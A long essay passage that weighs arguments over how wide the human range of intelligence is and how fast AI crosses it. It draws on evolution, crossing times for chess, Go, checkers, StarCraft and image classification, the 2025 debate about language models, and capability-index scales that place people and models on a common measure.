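Christiano argues that evolution was hardly selecting for the skills that make humans powerful, such as technology, science and passing on knowledge, because a chimp's success depends very little on them. Evolution doesn't favour a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain much less from shared knowledge than their group does. When circumstances changed and these skills began to matter, simple changes that selection had not favoured before could bring huge gains. In general, Christiano expects an optimiser to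 make steady progress on what it is optimising, while anything else can change abruptly. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of all selection acted on the skills behind technology for 50 million years, and 50 percent did for the next 5 million. If each unit of selection produced the same improvement throughout, the skills would improve five times as much in the shorter period, and fifty times as fast. An observer who knew only the dates would think that a breakthrough had occurred, although the skills had never become easier to improve.

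A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives an everyday example. A student who has spent years on physics needs abstract algebra for a research project and picks it up much faster than a beginner would. A graph of the student's algebra skill would show a sudden leap, even though there was no leap in the physics they had been studying all along.

For Christiano's explanation to work, chimps must have been a few simple changes away from a useful culture. Ngo is unsure of this and gives three possible reasons why chimps never developed one. The main reason may be that culture isn't much use to an animal with a chimp's other abilities (40 percent likely, in Ngo's estimate), that evolution failed to select for it directly (45 percent), or that it was too complex for chimps to acquire (15 percent). Only the second reason fits Christiano's argument well.

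The first possibility would mean a jump even under steady selection, because of the arithmetic of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes along a chain whose expected length is

1 / (1 − *p*).

With 90 percent accuracy the chain has 10 links, with 95 percent it has 20, and with 99 percent it has 100. If a species' accuracy improved steadily, the value of culture would rise sharply as accuracy neared 100 percent. A commenter on the post objected that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so even if each skill takes hold abruptly, the number of skills a species can pass on may grow gradually. Ngo called this a good point but added that copying accuracy probably matters more when one skill builds on another.

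Ngo proposes a thought experiment to settle the matter. Breeders take monkeys and, in each generation, select those that make the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until one group builds one. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than our ancestors' was. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the one our ancestors made.

Christiano also argues that AI developers will keep aiming at the right target. Ngo put only a 30 percent probability on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also can't always directly optimise for what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on an easily measured task and hoped that the skills would generalise.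 A commenter replied that people are still far better than evolution at pursuing distant goals, and that evolution's problem was not selecting for intelligence at all.

Yudkowsky replies to Christiano that what evolution was selecting for doesn't explain everything. He argues that because evolution happened to produce humans, some modest addition to a chimp-like mind must open up a huge number of new fields at once, and AI researchers might find it by accident too. He also thinks that stronger selection can't have changed the brain very much, because layers that depend on one another can only evolve in turn. A thousandfold increase in selection pressure, sustained for millions of years, might have produced a new organ, but our brains look like enlarged chimp brains.

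Some of the human advantage may also have come from a one-time gain, the ability to build on what others have learned. Yudkowsky suggests that a thousand people who pass on just 1 percent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, while going from 1 percent to 99 percent might bring a much smaller gain. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a similar argument against the expectation that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead during training. For most of evolution, whatever an animal learned in its lifetime died with it, and humans advanced rapidly once they could pass on what they learned. AI training never had this limit, because a developer can keep everything a system has learned and continue from there.

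Christiano's answer therefore greatly weakens the case for a sudden jump, but it doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's more modest conclusion. Intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve on the way from ape to human, so engineers have no particular reason to expect progress to stall at the human level.

Neither conclusion is a measure of how wide the human range is. Evolution took millions of years to get from apes to humans, but there was no separate period in which it got from the village idiot to Einstein, because people of very different ability are born in every generation.

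### One training run and a whole field

People who say that AI will cross the human range "fast" may mean that a single system will improve quickly from weak to superhuman as it trains. Or they may mean that the research field will take little time to get from its first system at the bottom of the range to its first system above the top, with many separate systems in between. Crossing time, as defined earlier, is the time the field takes.

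A single program can cross the range of human ability much faster than the field as a whole did. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and passed the best humans within hours. The first programs to play either game as well as a weak human had appeared decades earlier. The forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* measures progress by those decades rather than by AlphaZero's hours of training, but allows that the hours may be a better guide to how quickly a truly transformative AI would cross the human range.

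A training run that passes quickly through the human range is poor evidence that the range is narrow. As a simplified example, suppose a task's human range spans a factor of 100 in training compute, and that a partly trained system is as good as a finished one that used the same amount. A developer trains a system for 100 days with exactly enough compute to reach the top of the range. The system enters the range after one day and spends the other 99 inside it. A richer developer uses 100 times as much compute, also over 100 days, and its system enters the range after about 14 minutes and leaves it at the end of the first day. The range is equally wide in both cases, but the second system crosses it faster because its developer could afford far more compute than the task needed. The field may have taken years to be able to afford that much.

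What the public sees depends on the gaps between successive systems. If each new model uses ten times as much compute as the last, a range that spans a factor of 100 will contain about two of them. A range that spans a factor of three will often contain none, and people would go from a model that is worse than nearly everybody to one that is better than everybody without ever using one in between. The positions in the debate therefore make different predictions for the two speeds:

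| Position | One training run | The field's successive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range (Yudkowsky) | Crosses in a small part of its training, once it has the right design | Few or none land in the range, and self-improvement could cut the crossing to weeks or hours |
| Wide range (Grace) | May be quick or slow, depending mostly on the compute available | Many land in the range, over years or decades |
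| Steady optimisation (Christiano) | Can pick up single skills abruptly | Become more useful smoothly, though quickly by historical standards |
| No single scale | Passes people at different skills at different times | No one date marks the crossing |

Christiano accepted that the usual training method for neural networks, which adjusts the network a little after each batch of examples, can switch quite suddenly from not selecting for a skill to selecting for it. But he denied that the machine learning community as a whole switches this way. The gradual progress he expects would still be fast. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and doubling in four years would be several times faster than the economy doubles now.

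If an AI takes over the research, the two speeds could become the same, because the field would then advance as fast as the AI improved itself. Yudkowsky expects such an AI to prefer rewriting its own code to waiting for new chips. An improvement of 0.1 percent an hour compounds to more than six thousandfold in a year, which is faster than a hundredfold a year. Grace's distinction between copies and designs does not rule out this scenario, since the AI would be doing the design work itself.

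The speeds could also come close together if researchers found a better design late, when hardware was already plentiful. *Foom & Doom 1*, a forum post, predicts that superintelligence will come from a very different, more brain-like kind of AI, and not from scaling up today's language models, as is commonly assumed. Finding a good design probably takes much more computing power than training it, so whoever found one might be able to train it at a huge scale almost immediately. AI Impacts replies that a new system normally replaces one that is only slightly worse, which keeps the overall advance gradual. But if the new design were far better than anything before it, that reply would fail, and the slow progress of older designs would be a poor guide to how fast the new one would cross the human range.

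## Chess, Go and other single tasks as evidence

AI has already crossed the human range at several single tasks, most of them games. By 2017, as a commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out, a phone could run a chess program that beat Magnus Carlsen. The dates on which programs passed weak players and then strong ones record real crossings, so both sides of the dispute cite them, and they often cite the same game.

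In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, beat an 11-year-old child who had given it a handicap of 11 stones. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander cites this history in his *Superintelligence FAQ* as evidence that AI passes people quickly, since programs went from never beating a professional to beating a champion in six months. Grace's graph of the same game shows Go programs improving fairly gradually for decades before AlphaGo. Both accounts have the dates right, but Alexander measures progress from the level of a professional and Grace measures it from the level of a beginner.

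### Time below the range and time inside it

AI Impacts listed its first cases in 2015. Chess programs took about forty years to rise from 1300 to 2800 Elo. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the distance from a beginner to a top professional, and checkers programs took about forty to get from a respectable amateur to the world's best. By 2020 the group had dated more tasks and had also looked for the first program at each one:

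| Task | First program | Beginner level | Top human level | Years below the range | Years inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 5 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | about 0 | 49 |
| Go | 1968 | before 1987 | 2017 | under 19 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 | about 0 | about 20 |
| Classifying photographs | 1998 or earlier | 2012 | 2015 | 14 or more | 3 |

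On Yudkowsky's line, the village idiot is far from a mouse and close to Einstein. If this is right, the last two columns should show a steadily advancing field spending most of its time below the human range and very little inside it. Only the photographs fit this pattern. In checkers, chess and StarCraft, the proportions are reversed.

The years programs spent below the human range are weak evidence, though. The first complete chess program already played about as well as a beginner, because a programmer can type in the rules and a simple way of comparing positions. It had not gone from a mouse's intelligence to a person's. Someone who thinks the human range is narrow can fairly refuse to count the zero in the table, because it shows how easy it is to write a bad chess program.

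The three years for photographs also depend on a very small sample of people. On ImageNet, an answer counts as right if the correct label is among five guesses. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, all members of the group or their friends, took the test. They got 74 to 89 percent right, with a median of 81 percent, which a program first beat in 2012. The top of the range was a single person who had studied the categories and got 94.9 percent right, and a program did slightly better in 2015. But the best program of 2010 had already got 72 percent right, almost as many as the weakest of the five people. If the range starts with that person, the crossing took up to five years.

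AI Impacts also included the television quiz Jeopardy, in which IBM's program Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings in 2011. Watson took two or three years to get from the level of a lesser champion to above the best. AI Impacts didn't know how a beginner would score, but would have been surprised if the distance from beginner to champion were less than four times what Watson covered, which suggests that programs would take at least a decade to cross it. That estimate assumes Watson's pace throughout, but programs might have covered the lower part of the range much faster, since a weak contestant mostly lacks facts, and a computer can store an encyclopedia.

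### Where the range starts and stops

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) covers the period from 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above the highest rating of any human player. Programs gained about 2,100 points in those 49 years, or 43 a year. By a common rule of thumb, a beginner is rated 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. At an even pace, programs would have taken about 16 years each to go from beginner to average, from average to professional, and from professional to better than the best human. So crossing the human range took 49 years if the range starts with beginners, and about 16 if it starts with professionals.

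The end point is also a matter of choice. Using Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov would shorten the crossing to 40 years, but one match doesn't prove a higher rating, and Deep Blue was a specially built supercomputer, whereas Rybka ran on ordinary computers. The starting point is uncertain because nobody seems to have good data. One published graph puts a machine at 800 in 1957 and another puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, and neither gives its sources. The second graph apparently dates from before 1993, so the last part of the forty-year climb in the 2015 list began as a forecast that turned out to be roughly right.

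In checkers, the date when AI finished crossing the human range depends on one player, Marion Tinsley. The program Chinook won the right to challenge for the world title in 1990, and by then it may have been as good as anyone except Tinsley. In 1994 it drew six games against Tinsley, the world champion, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, which made Chinook champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses 1994 as the end date. It also quotes a description of Tinsley as far better than even his closest rival, so the gap between the two best human players was large.

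Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the end of the crossing to December 2018, when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa 5–0. MaNa seems to have ranked 13th in that year's main competition, so this was not yet the top of the human range. The following year, AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 players in Europe, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so up to 135 players were still at its level or above.

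StarCraft also shows how hard it can be to define the task. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought this mostly correct. AlphaStar was further along if speed and accuracy count as skill at StarCraft than if only strategy counts. The estimate of when programs could beat beginners also comes from a different game. Korzekwa's impression is that hobbyists could write a program that beat a new player when the original StarCraft came out in 1998, but AlphaStar played the 2010 sequel.

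For some tasks, nobody has measured the bottom of the human range. One is detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that doctors look for in photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye specialists, who on average detected 82 percent of the diseased cases and correctly cleared 95 percent of the healthy ones. The first program, in 1996, detected 88.4 percent and cleared 83.5 percent, so it missed fewer diseased cases than the specialists but raised false alarms more than three times as often. In 2016 a Google program detected 97.5 percent and cleared 93.4 percent.

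Johnson describes this as about ten years from just below expert level to slightly above it, though the dates are twenty years apart. Either figure covers only the top of the range, because the comparison includes no medical students or untrained people. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a forum post on five kinds of task, also notes that researchers test some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to tell when those programs passed a beginner.

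In medical practice, even the point at which programs pass human experts looks less definite. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs detected between 51 and 86 percent of the cases, and most did no better than human graders. An outstanding laboratory program can pass the experts years before the typical commercial program does.

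Driving has no agreed end point either. Self-driving cars have improved since 2017, when Alexander thought they had stalled. In 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and it reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have there. But a competent human can also drive on an unfamiliar mountain road in a snowstorm. According to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. AI has probably reached the upper part of the human range at driving safely around a mapped city, but in 2026 it was still moving through that range at driving wherever people do.

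### Years, points or computing power

Rating points give a different picture of chess from years alone, showing that programs improved about as fast after they passed the best humans as before. The best programs gained 43 points a year inside the human range and 47 a year from 2006 to July 2020, when the leader was rated 3558. These ratings are only roughly comparable with human ones, because programs earn them mostly against one another.

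Both sides can cite chess as evidence. The human range was wide enough that programs took half a century to cross it, as Grace argued, but there was also plenty of room above it, as Yudkowsky argued.

Go programs improved much faster at the end. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) give a rating of about 1900 for Crazy Stone, an earlier program. They give about 3100 for the version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional, in October 2015, and about 4800 for the version that beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. DeepMind's programs therefore gained about 1,700 points in 19 months, about 25 times the average rate in chess.

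Part of that speed came from spending more on hardware. The website computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors eleven months later. Strength leaps between those dates when graphed against time, but it would rise more gently when graphed against computing power. Hardware can't account for all of the speed, though. The 2015 version also needed 176 graphics chips, while the much stronger 2017 version ran on four of Google's own AI chips.

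Commenters on Slate Star Codex offered an explanation for the difference between the two games. A chess program can make up for poor judgement by looking more moves ahead, so programs improved steadily as computers got faster. Go has too many possible moves for this to work well, and programs improved slowly until somebody found a much better way to judge a position. One commenter guessed that many of the hard problems in AI are more like Go than chess. If that is right, the long, steady improvement in chess is the exception.

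We can also measure the chess range in computing power. Grace estimated that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 points, so the climb of 2,100 points would take 35 to 70 doublings from hardware alone, and even 35 doublings are a factor of about 34 billion. Computers did not improve that much in the 49 years up to Rybka. If their speed doubled every 18 months to two years, they went through 25 to 33 doublings, worth roughly 700 to 2,000 points. Hardware therefore supplied between a third and nine tenths of the climb, and better programming must have supplied the rest.

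The factor of 34 billion in computing power applies to one way of playing chess. A program that judges positions better needs to search fewer of them, so the same range of skill can correspond to a much smaller factor.

### The first program or the last

The timeline of a whole field also includes years in which hardly anybody worked on the problem. In 1962 a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player whom IBM's newsletter described as one of the best in the country. Nealey had never played in a major championship and did not win his state's title until four years later. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the exaggerated victory gave people the false impression that checkers was solved. Researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years.

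The Chinook project began at the same university in 1989 and won the checkers title five years later, according to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*. So checkers took 38 years counting from the first decent program, at most 13 if we leave out the years of neglect, and five counting from the start of Chinook. Chinook's designers deserve less credit than the last figure suggests, because they could use computers that did not exist in Samuel's time. They had worked out perfect play for 7 million endgame positions in 1989 and for 444 billion by 1994.

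AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, widens the gap between the two clocks further. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero started with an untrained neural network that made random moves. It combined the network with a search through possible moves and played against itself. After each round of games, training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The better network made the search stronger, which produced better games for the next round.

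According to Redwood Research's reading of a DeepMind graph, one version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 2400 after about 15 hours of training, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player. After about 40 hours it had reached 4000, somewhat above the best human. By the Elo formula, the program at hour 15 would have scored about one point in 10,000 games against itself at hour 40. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

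The same two games now have crossing times of decades, months or hours, depending on where we start the clock:

| Where the clock starts | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| First program at beginner level | 49 years | over 30 years |
| First program at professional level | about 16 years, at an even pace | 19 months |
| One self-taught program during training | hours | 25 hours, from about the 1,000th-best player |

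Even the 25 hours don't clearly favour the narrow view. AlphaGo Zero needed 15 hours to get from random moves to the level of the 1,000th-best human, and 25 more to pass the remaining 999, so the short stretch at the top took longer than everything below it. Supporters of the narrow view can answer that training times should be compared as a ratio, and that total training time less than tripled between the two levels.

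Redwood Research gives reasons to think the curve exaggerates the speed. Developers usually make smaller training adjustments late in a run, which brings out gains that earlier training made possible. A small network also learns quickly at first and then falls behind a larger one. DeepMind's strongest version used a larger network and seems to have needed more computing power to reach ratings of both 2400 and 4000. Redwood Research also guesses, from circumstantial evidence, that the original AlphaGo moved through the human range considerably more slowly. It still uses the curve for a rough estimate of how many standard deviations of skill extra computing power adds.

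The main objection to the 25-hour figure is that it leaves out the earlier work that made the program possible. DeepMind's researchers could draw on decades of work on neural networks, searching through moves and learning from rewards, and they had already built several versions of AlphaGo that showed which combination worked. A team starting from the methods of 1987 could not have trained such a program, however long they ran the training.

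The objection is right about the methods, but AlphaGo Zero did not rely on most of the work that earlier researchers had put into Go itself. Apart from the rules, its only input was the positions of the black and white stones. It needed neither the few hand-designed features of earlier versions nor the fast random games they used to estimate who would win.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that human experts had refined the strongest chess programs over several decades. Their program, AlphaZero, replaced that refinement with a few hours of self-play. Researchers would have crossed the human range much sooner if they had known of this method and had the hardware for it. Predictions of how long a future crossing will take therefore have to allow for time spent on methods that turn out to be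 inferior.

Some commenters on Slate Star Codex suggested that chess programs had spent so long in the human range because humans taught them. Programmers specified which pieces and positions were good, and strong players tuned the details, so the programs ended up playing about as well as their teachers. AlphaGo Zero, which had no human teachers, fits this explanation, but it isn't a clean test because it differed from its predecessors in many other ways.

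### Which tasks have a record

AI Impacts acknowledged in 2015 that most of its cases were board games, and that it hadn't looked closely enough at Texas hold 'em poker, arithmetic or constraint satisfaction (problems such as timetabling) to include them. Grace added that backgammon programs had taken about two decades. She also noted that chess, Go, poker and backgammon programs use different algorithms, but that the games are similar enough that they could all be exceptions.

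Chess and Go are probably exceptional because people have turned them into sports. Millions of people play chess, a few of them practise for decades, and a world championship identifies the best. The human range in chess therefore runs from people who have just learned the rules to people who have done little else since childhood. Nobody trains from the age of six to label photographs, and the expert who got 5.1 percent of the ImageNet labels wrong had practised on a few hundred pictures. With a professional league and prize money, the best humans would surely do better than that, and programs would have needed longer than three years to pass them. So programs seem to cross the human range slowly partly because people made the task a sport, and the tasks with the best records are the ones that became sports.

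Slow crossings are also overrepresented among the contests going on at any one time, because they last longer. But a list of finished crossings is biased toward fast ones. Electronic computers were about seventy years old when AI Impacts made its first list, so no crossing on it could have lasted longer than that, and one that takes 150 years won't appear on such a list for a long time.

Robots' handling of objects may be one of these very slow cases. AI Impacts thought in 2015 that robots were still at the low end of the human range. It cited an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that, in 20 years, robotic grasping had covered less than one percent of the distance to human level. At that pace, the full distance would take more than 2,000 years. The figure is not a forecast, but leaving such tasks out makes the average crossing of the human range look faster than it is.

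We can't correct for these biases by counting more tasks, because nobody knows what a fair sample of tasks would be. Kaj Sotala made this point in the discussion of Alexander's essay. Arithmetic could count as one task or as four, and long division could be a fifth. Most crossings would appear instantaneous if we split up the skills that computers learned at once, but would appear to take decades if we counted every board game separately.

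The records still rule out a human range so narrow that AI must cross it quickly at every task, because chess programs spent 49 years inside it despite almost continuous work on them. But a general AI would have to do a great many tasks, and we can't tell from the games how many of them are like chess.

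## Language models as a test of the claim

Large language models are the closest thing so far to a general AI. They learn to predict the next word of a text and then get further training to make them useful. The same model will attempt a chemistry exam, write a computer program or compose a poem, so progress in these models is better evidence about general ability than progress at any one game.

In August 2025 a user on X wrote that the drawing of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he pointed out that AI had crossed it in less than 7 percent of its 75-year history, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably only reached the village idiot with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. In that case AI had been in the human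 range for little more than a year. He also said he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject, apparently one with Christiano about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

The last five of AI's 75 years are 7 percent of the time, but they may contain more than 7 percent of the work. A handful of people worked on AI in the 1950s, and by 2025 it was an enormous industry. If the effort had grown by 20 percent every year, the last five years would contain 60 percent of all the effort. If it had doubled every year, they would contain 97 percent. I made up these growth rates, but with any steady growth the last five years contain a larger share of the effort than of the time.

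### What Yudkowsky conceded

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work at Yudkowsky's research institute, took up the exchange on LessWrong. He had long considered the village idiot claim the most obvious case where Yudkowsky and his colleagues were badly wrong about AI. Adam Scholl asked him what evidence he had in mind. Scholl read the essay as saying that the familiar differences between people, or between people and animals, tell us little about how much intelligence is possible. Language models haven't produced any evidence against that.

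Shlegeris withdrew the criticism, but Yudkowsky told him he didn't need to. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and hadn't thought either of them was talking about the space above Einstein. So he gave up the claim that AI would cross the human range quickly, at least in its original strength, but kept the claim that there is room above that range.

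Several people in the discussion thought five years, or even ten, still counted as fast. One of them would call the curve close to vertical even if AI needed two more breakthroughs and another decade to get past Einstein. Shlegeris replied that he remembered people at the institute making much stronger predictions, that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months.

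Scholl also noted that the old debates were mostly about how fast AI would improve once it was much more advanced than the models of 2025. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was based on how quickly the world economy doubles, and no unusual doubling had begun. On that view, language models have tested how long AI takes to cross the human range, but not how fast it will improve beyond it.

### Did imitation slow the models down?

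Some participants thought the human range could be narrow even though language models were taking years to cross it. Thane Ruthenis attributed the slow pace to the way the models learn. Developers can easily collect ordinary human writing from the internet, and a model that learns to imitate it quickly becomes roughly as capable as an ordinary person. Examples of brilliant thinking are much rarer, so progress then becomes very slow. If this is right, the models stayed near the human level because they lacked better examples to learn from, which is similar to how some people explain the slow progress of early chess programs.

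Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that the measurements showed no such slowdown. METR's time horizon had kept rising smoothly, if anything faster than when companies were mainly scaling up the imitation stage. Ruthenis answered that he meant that a single training run takes a model from random settings to roughly human level within months, and people then have to work out each further improvement. In Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, a single run takes one system from nothing to superintelligence. A third participant thought the two agreed about the facts but were judging whether progress was sudden over different spans of time.

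Later data are evidence against the crawl. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI progress. Progress had sped up on a general index of AI ability, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

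The speed-up doesn't refute Ruthenis's explanation of why imitation stalls, because developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely words. Imitation may have stalled near the human level just as another method became available. But Ruthenis had expected reinforcement learning to be less efficient and less general. The expectation about efficiency looks wrong for mathematics and programming. The one about generality may still be right, since, as Epoch AI notes, a computer can easily check the answers in those fields, and the acceleration may not extend to work where it can't.

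### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Another participant suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a huge amount of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. A language model has read more than any person could in many lifetimes, including many worked solutions, but it needs far more examples than a person to learn something new. Adding knowledge improves performance less than adding intelligence, so models that advance mainly by knowing more will move slowly through the human range. Tiny differences between brains might still separate idiots from geniuses.

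A critic of this view doubted that intelligence can be cleanly separated from knowledge. In experiments, young children differ from chimps mainly in how readily they copy others, and much less in how well they solve problems on their own. Great scientists are often foolish outside their own field. If human brilliance is largely knowing how to solve particular kinds of problems, then a model that gains such knowledge is gaining intelligence, and its slow progress is a fair measure of the range of human intelligence.

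The two also disagreed about what games show. A person improves far more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. The critic answered that nobody had tried hard to make programs learn from few games, because a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. Larger networks also learn more from each example, and game-playing networks are perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than a brain.

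### A different kind of mind

Ruthenis also argued that if the models reach their results in a different way from people, the time they take tells us little about how fast a machine with humanlike intelligence would get from the village idiot to Einstein. He still expected Yudkowsky's picture to come true once somebody built such a machine. *Foom & Doom 1* puts a number on this expectation, estimating that the more brain-like kind of AI it describes would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for language models, the same gap takes millions of person-years of research.

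Yudkowsky allowed for this defence in his 2013 footnote about *Homo erectus*, so his supporters didn't invent it to rescue the claim after 2025. But the defence makes the claim much narrower. A forecaster in 2008 who used the drawing to predict AI progress would have been wrong about the only general systems built since.

Other participants questioned whether AI had entered the human range. One thought language models were already better than the worst therapists and tutors, but probably not as good as the least capable members of many professions at working alone for a long time. If the village idiot is someone who can hold a job, AI may have started to cross the range later than test scores suggest.

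Another participant drew the simplest conclusion, that human performance had always varied enormously and that similar brains had never been a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly. This is Grace's argument, which the participant admitted to having overlooked for years. Someone else observed that the weak model Llama 4 and the strong model GPT-5 have broadly similar designs, apart from various tweaks, and thought this vindicated Yudkowsky's view of Einstein and the village idiot. The same person compared a very small model to a chimp, but small models share the broad design too. The comparison therefore shows how much performance can vary within one design, which supports Grace at least as well as Yudkowsky.

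### Placing people on an AI scale

All these arguments assume some way of telling when a model passes a given kind of person. The most systematic attempt starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind it. Each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The model's expected score on the test is

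score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This is Rasch's formula with a steepness parameter added, as in Lord's version, and applied to whole tests instead of single questions. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They set zero at the difficulty of one language test, so only differences on the scale are meaningful. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method gives each model a single number, whereas ADeLe rates each ability separately.

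The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab then added groups of people, treating each group as if it were another AI model. It took their scores from published studies and sorted them into human tiers:

| Human tier | Typical members | Position | When models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | online crowd workers | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | PhD students outside their own field | 1.54 | early 2024 |
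| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | teams of specialists | 2.97 | not yet |
| Top performer | the best individual scores | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

The experts score exactly halfway between the average person and the top performer, level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the forecast were right, AI would take about five years to go from the first tier to the last. The forecast extends the leading models' recent pace of improvement, which is faster than 0.55 units a year. At 0.55, going from GPT-5 (2.81 in this version) to the top performer would take 3.1 years instead of a little over two.

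The top tier has only two scores. One comes from a champion at guessing where a photograph was taken, and the other from a student with three Olympiad gold medals who got 90 percent on a set of competition problems. Most of the other groups have two to four scores each, and the studies used different time limits and rewards.

The formula also fits people badly. With all 38 tests included, it ranked the average person above the experts, because researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense puzzles, which are easy for people but hard for AI. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed eight such tests to get a sensible order. So the single scale works only on the technical and scientific tests where roughly the same things are difficult for people and AI, as critics of a single ranking would expect.

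Ho and colleagues' link between the index and METR's time horizon shows how far the two can diverge. They estimated that a model's horizon in minutes is about

e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

This gives about five seconds at the average person's 0.55 and two hours at the experts' 2.54. But most people can complete tasks far longer than five seconds, and experts work on projects for months. A model that matches a group of people on the index is therefore far from matching them at work. When a reader objected that average humans are still employable, the researchers agreed that a model that passes a tier can't necessarily replace the people in it.

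### Four scales instead of one

In late August 2026 the same researchers published a version with four abilities for each model and each human tier. Every test gives each ability its own weight, and the score depends on the weighted sum:

score = *f* + (1 − *f*) × S(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*).

Here the four *θ* are the test-taker's abilities, the four *a* are the test's weights, *d* is its difficulty, and S is the same S-shaped curve as before. The term *f* is the score from guessing, which is 25 percent on an exam with four options per question. On that exam, a test-taker whose weighted abilities match the difficulty gets 62.5 percent. Because the formula adds the weighted abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a formula in which a test requires every ability, but they couldn't get a stable answer from it.

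The researchers had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and test. The formula had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores, and many different sets of abilities fit the data equally well. So the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that higher human tiers are at least as good as lower ones at everything, so an expert is never worse than a generalist and a committee is never worse than its members. The second was that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before, though the data could outweigh this assumption.

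With both assumptions, all ten runs of the calculation found the same four abilities. The researchers named them after the tests that depend on them most:

| Ability | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract visual puzzles | above average people, near skilled generalists | pass experts in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
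| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | specialist science exams, research mathematics | above every human tier | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | long programming and office tasks | level with skilled generalists | pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question answering | reading and general knowledge | unknown, because nobody had run these tests on recent models | none |

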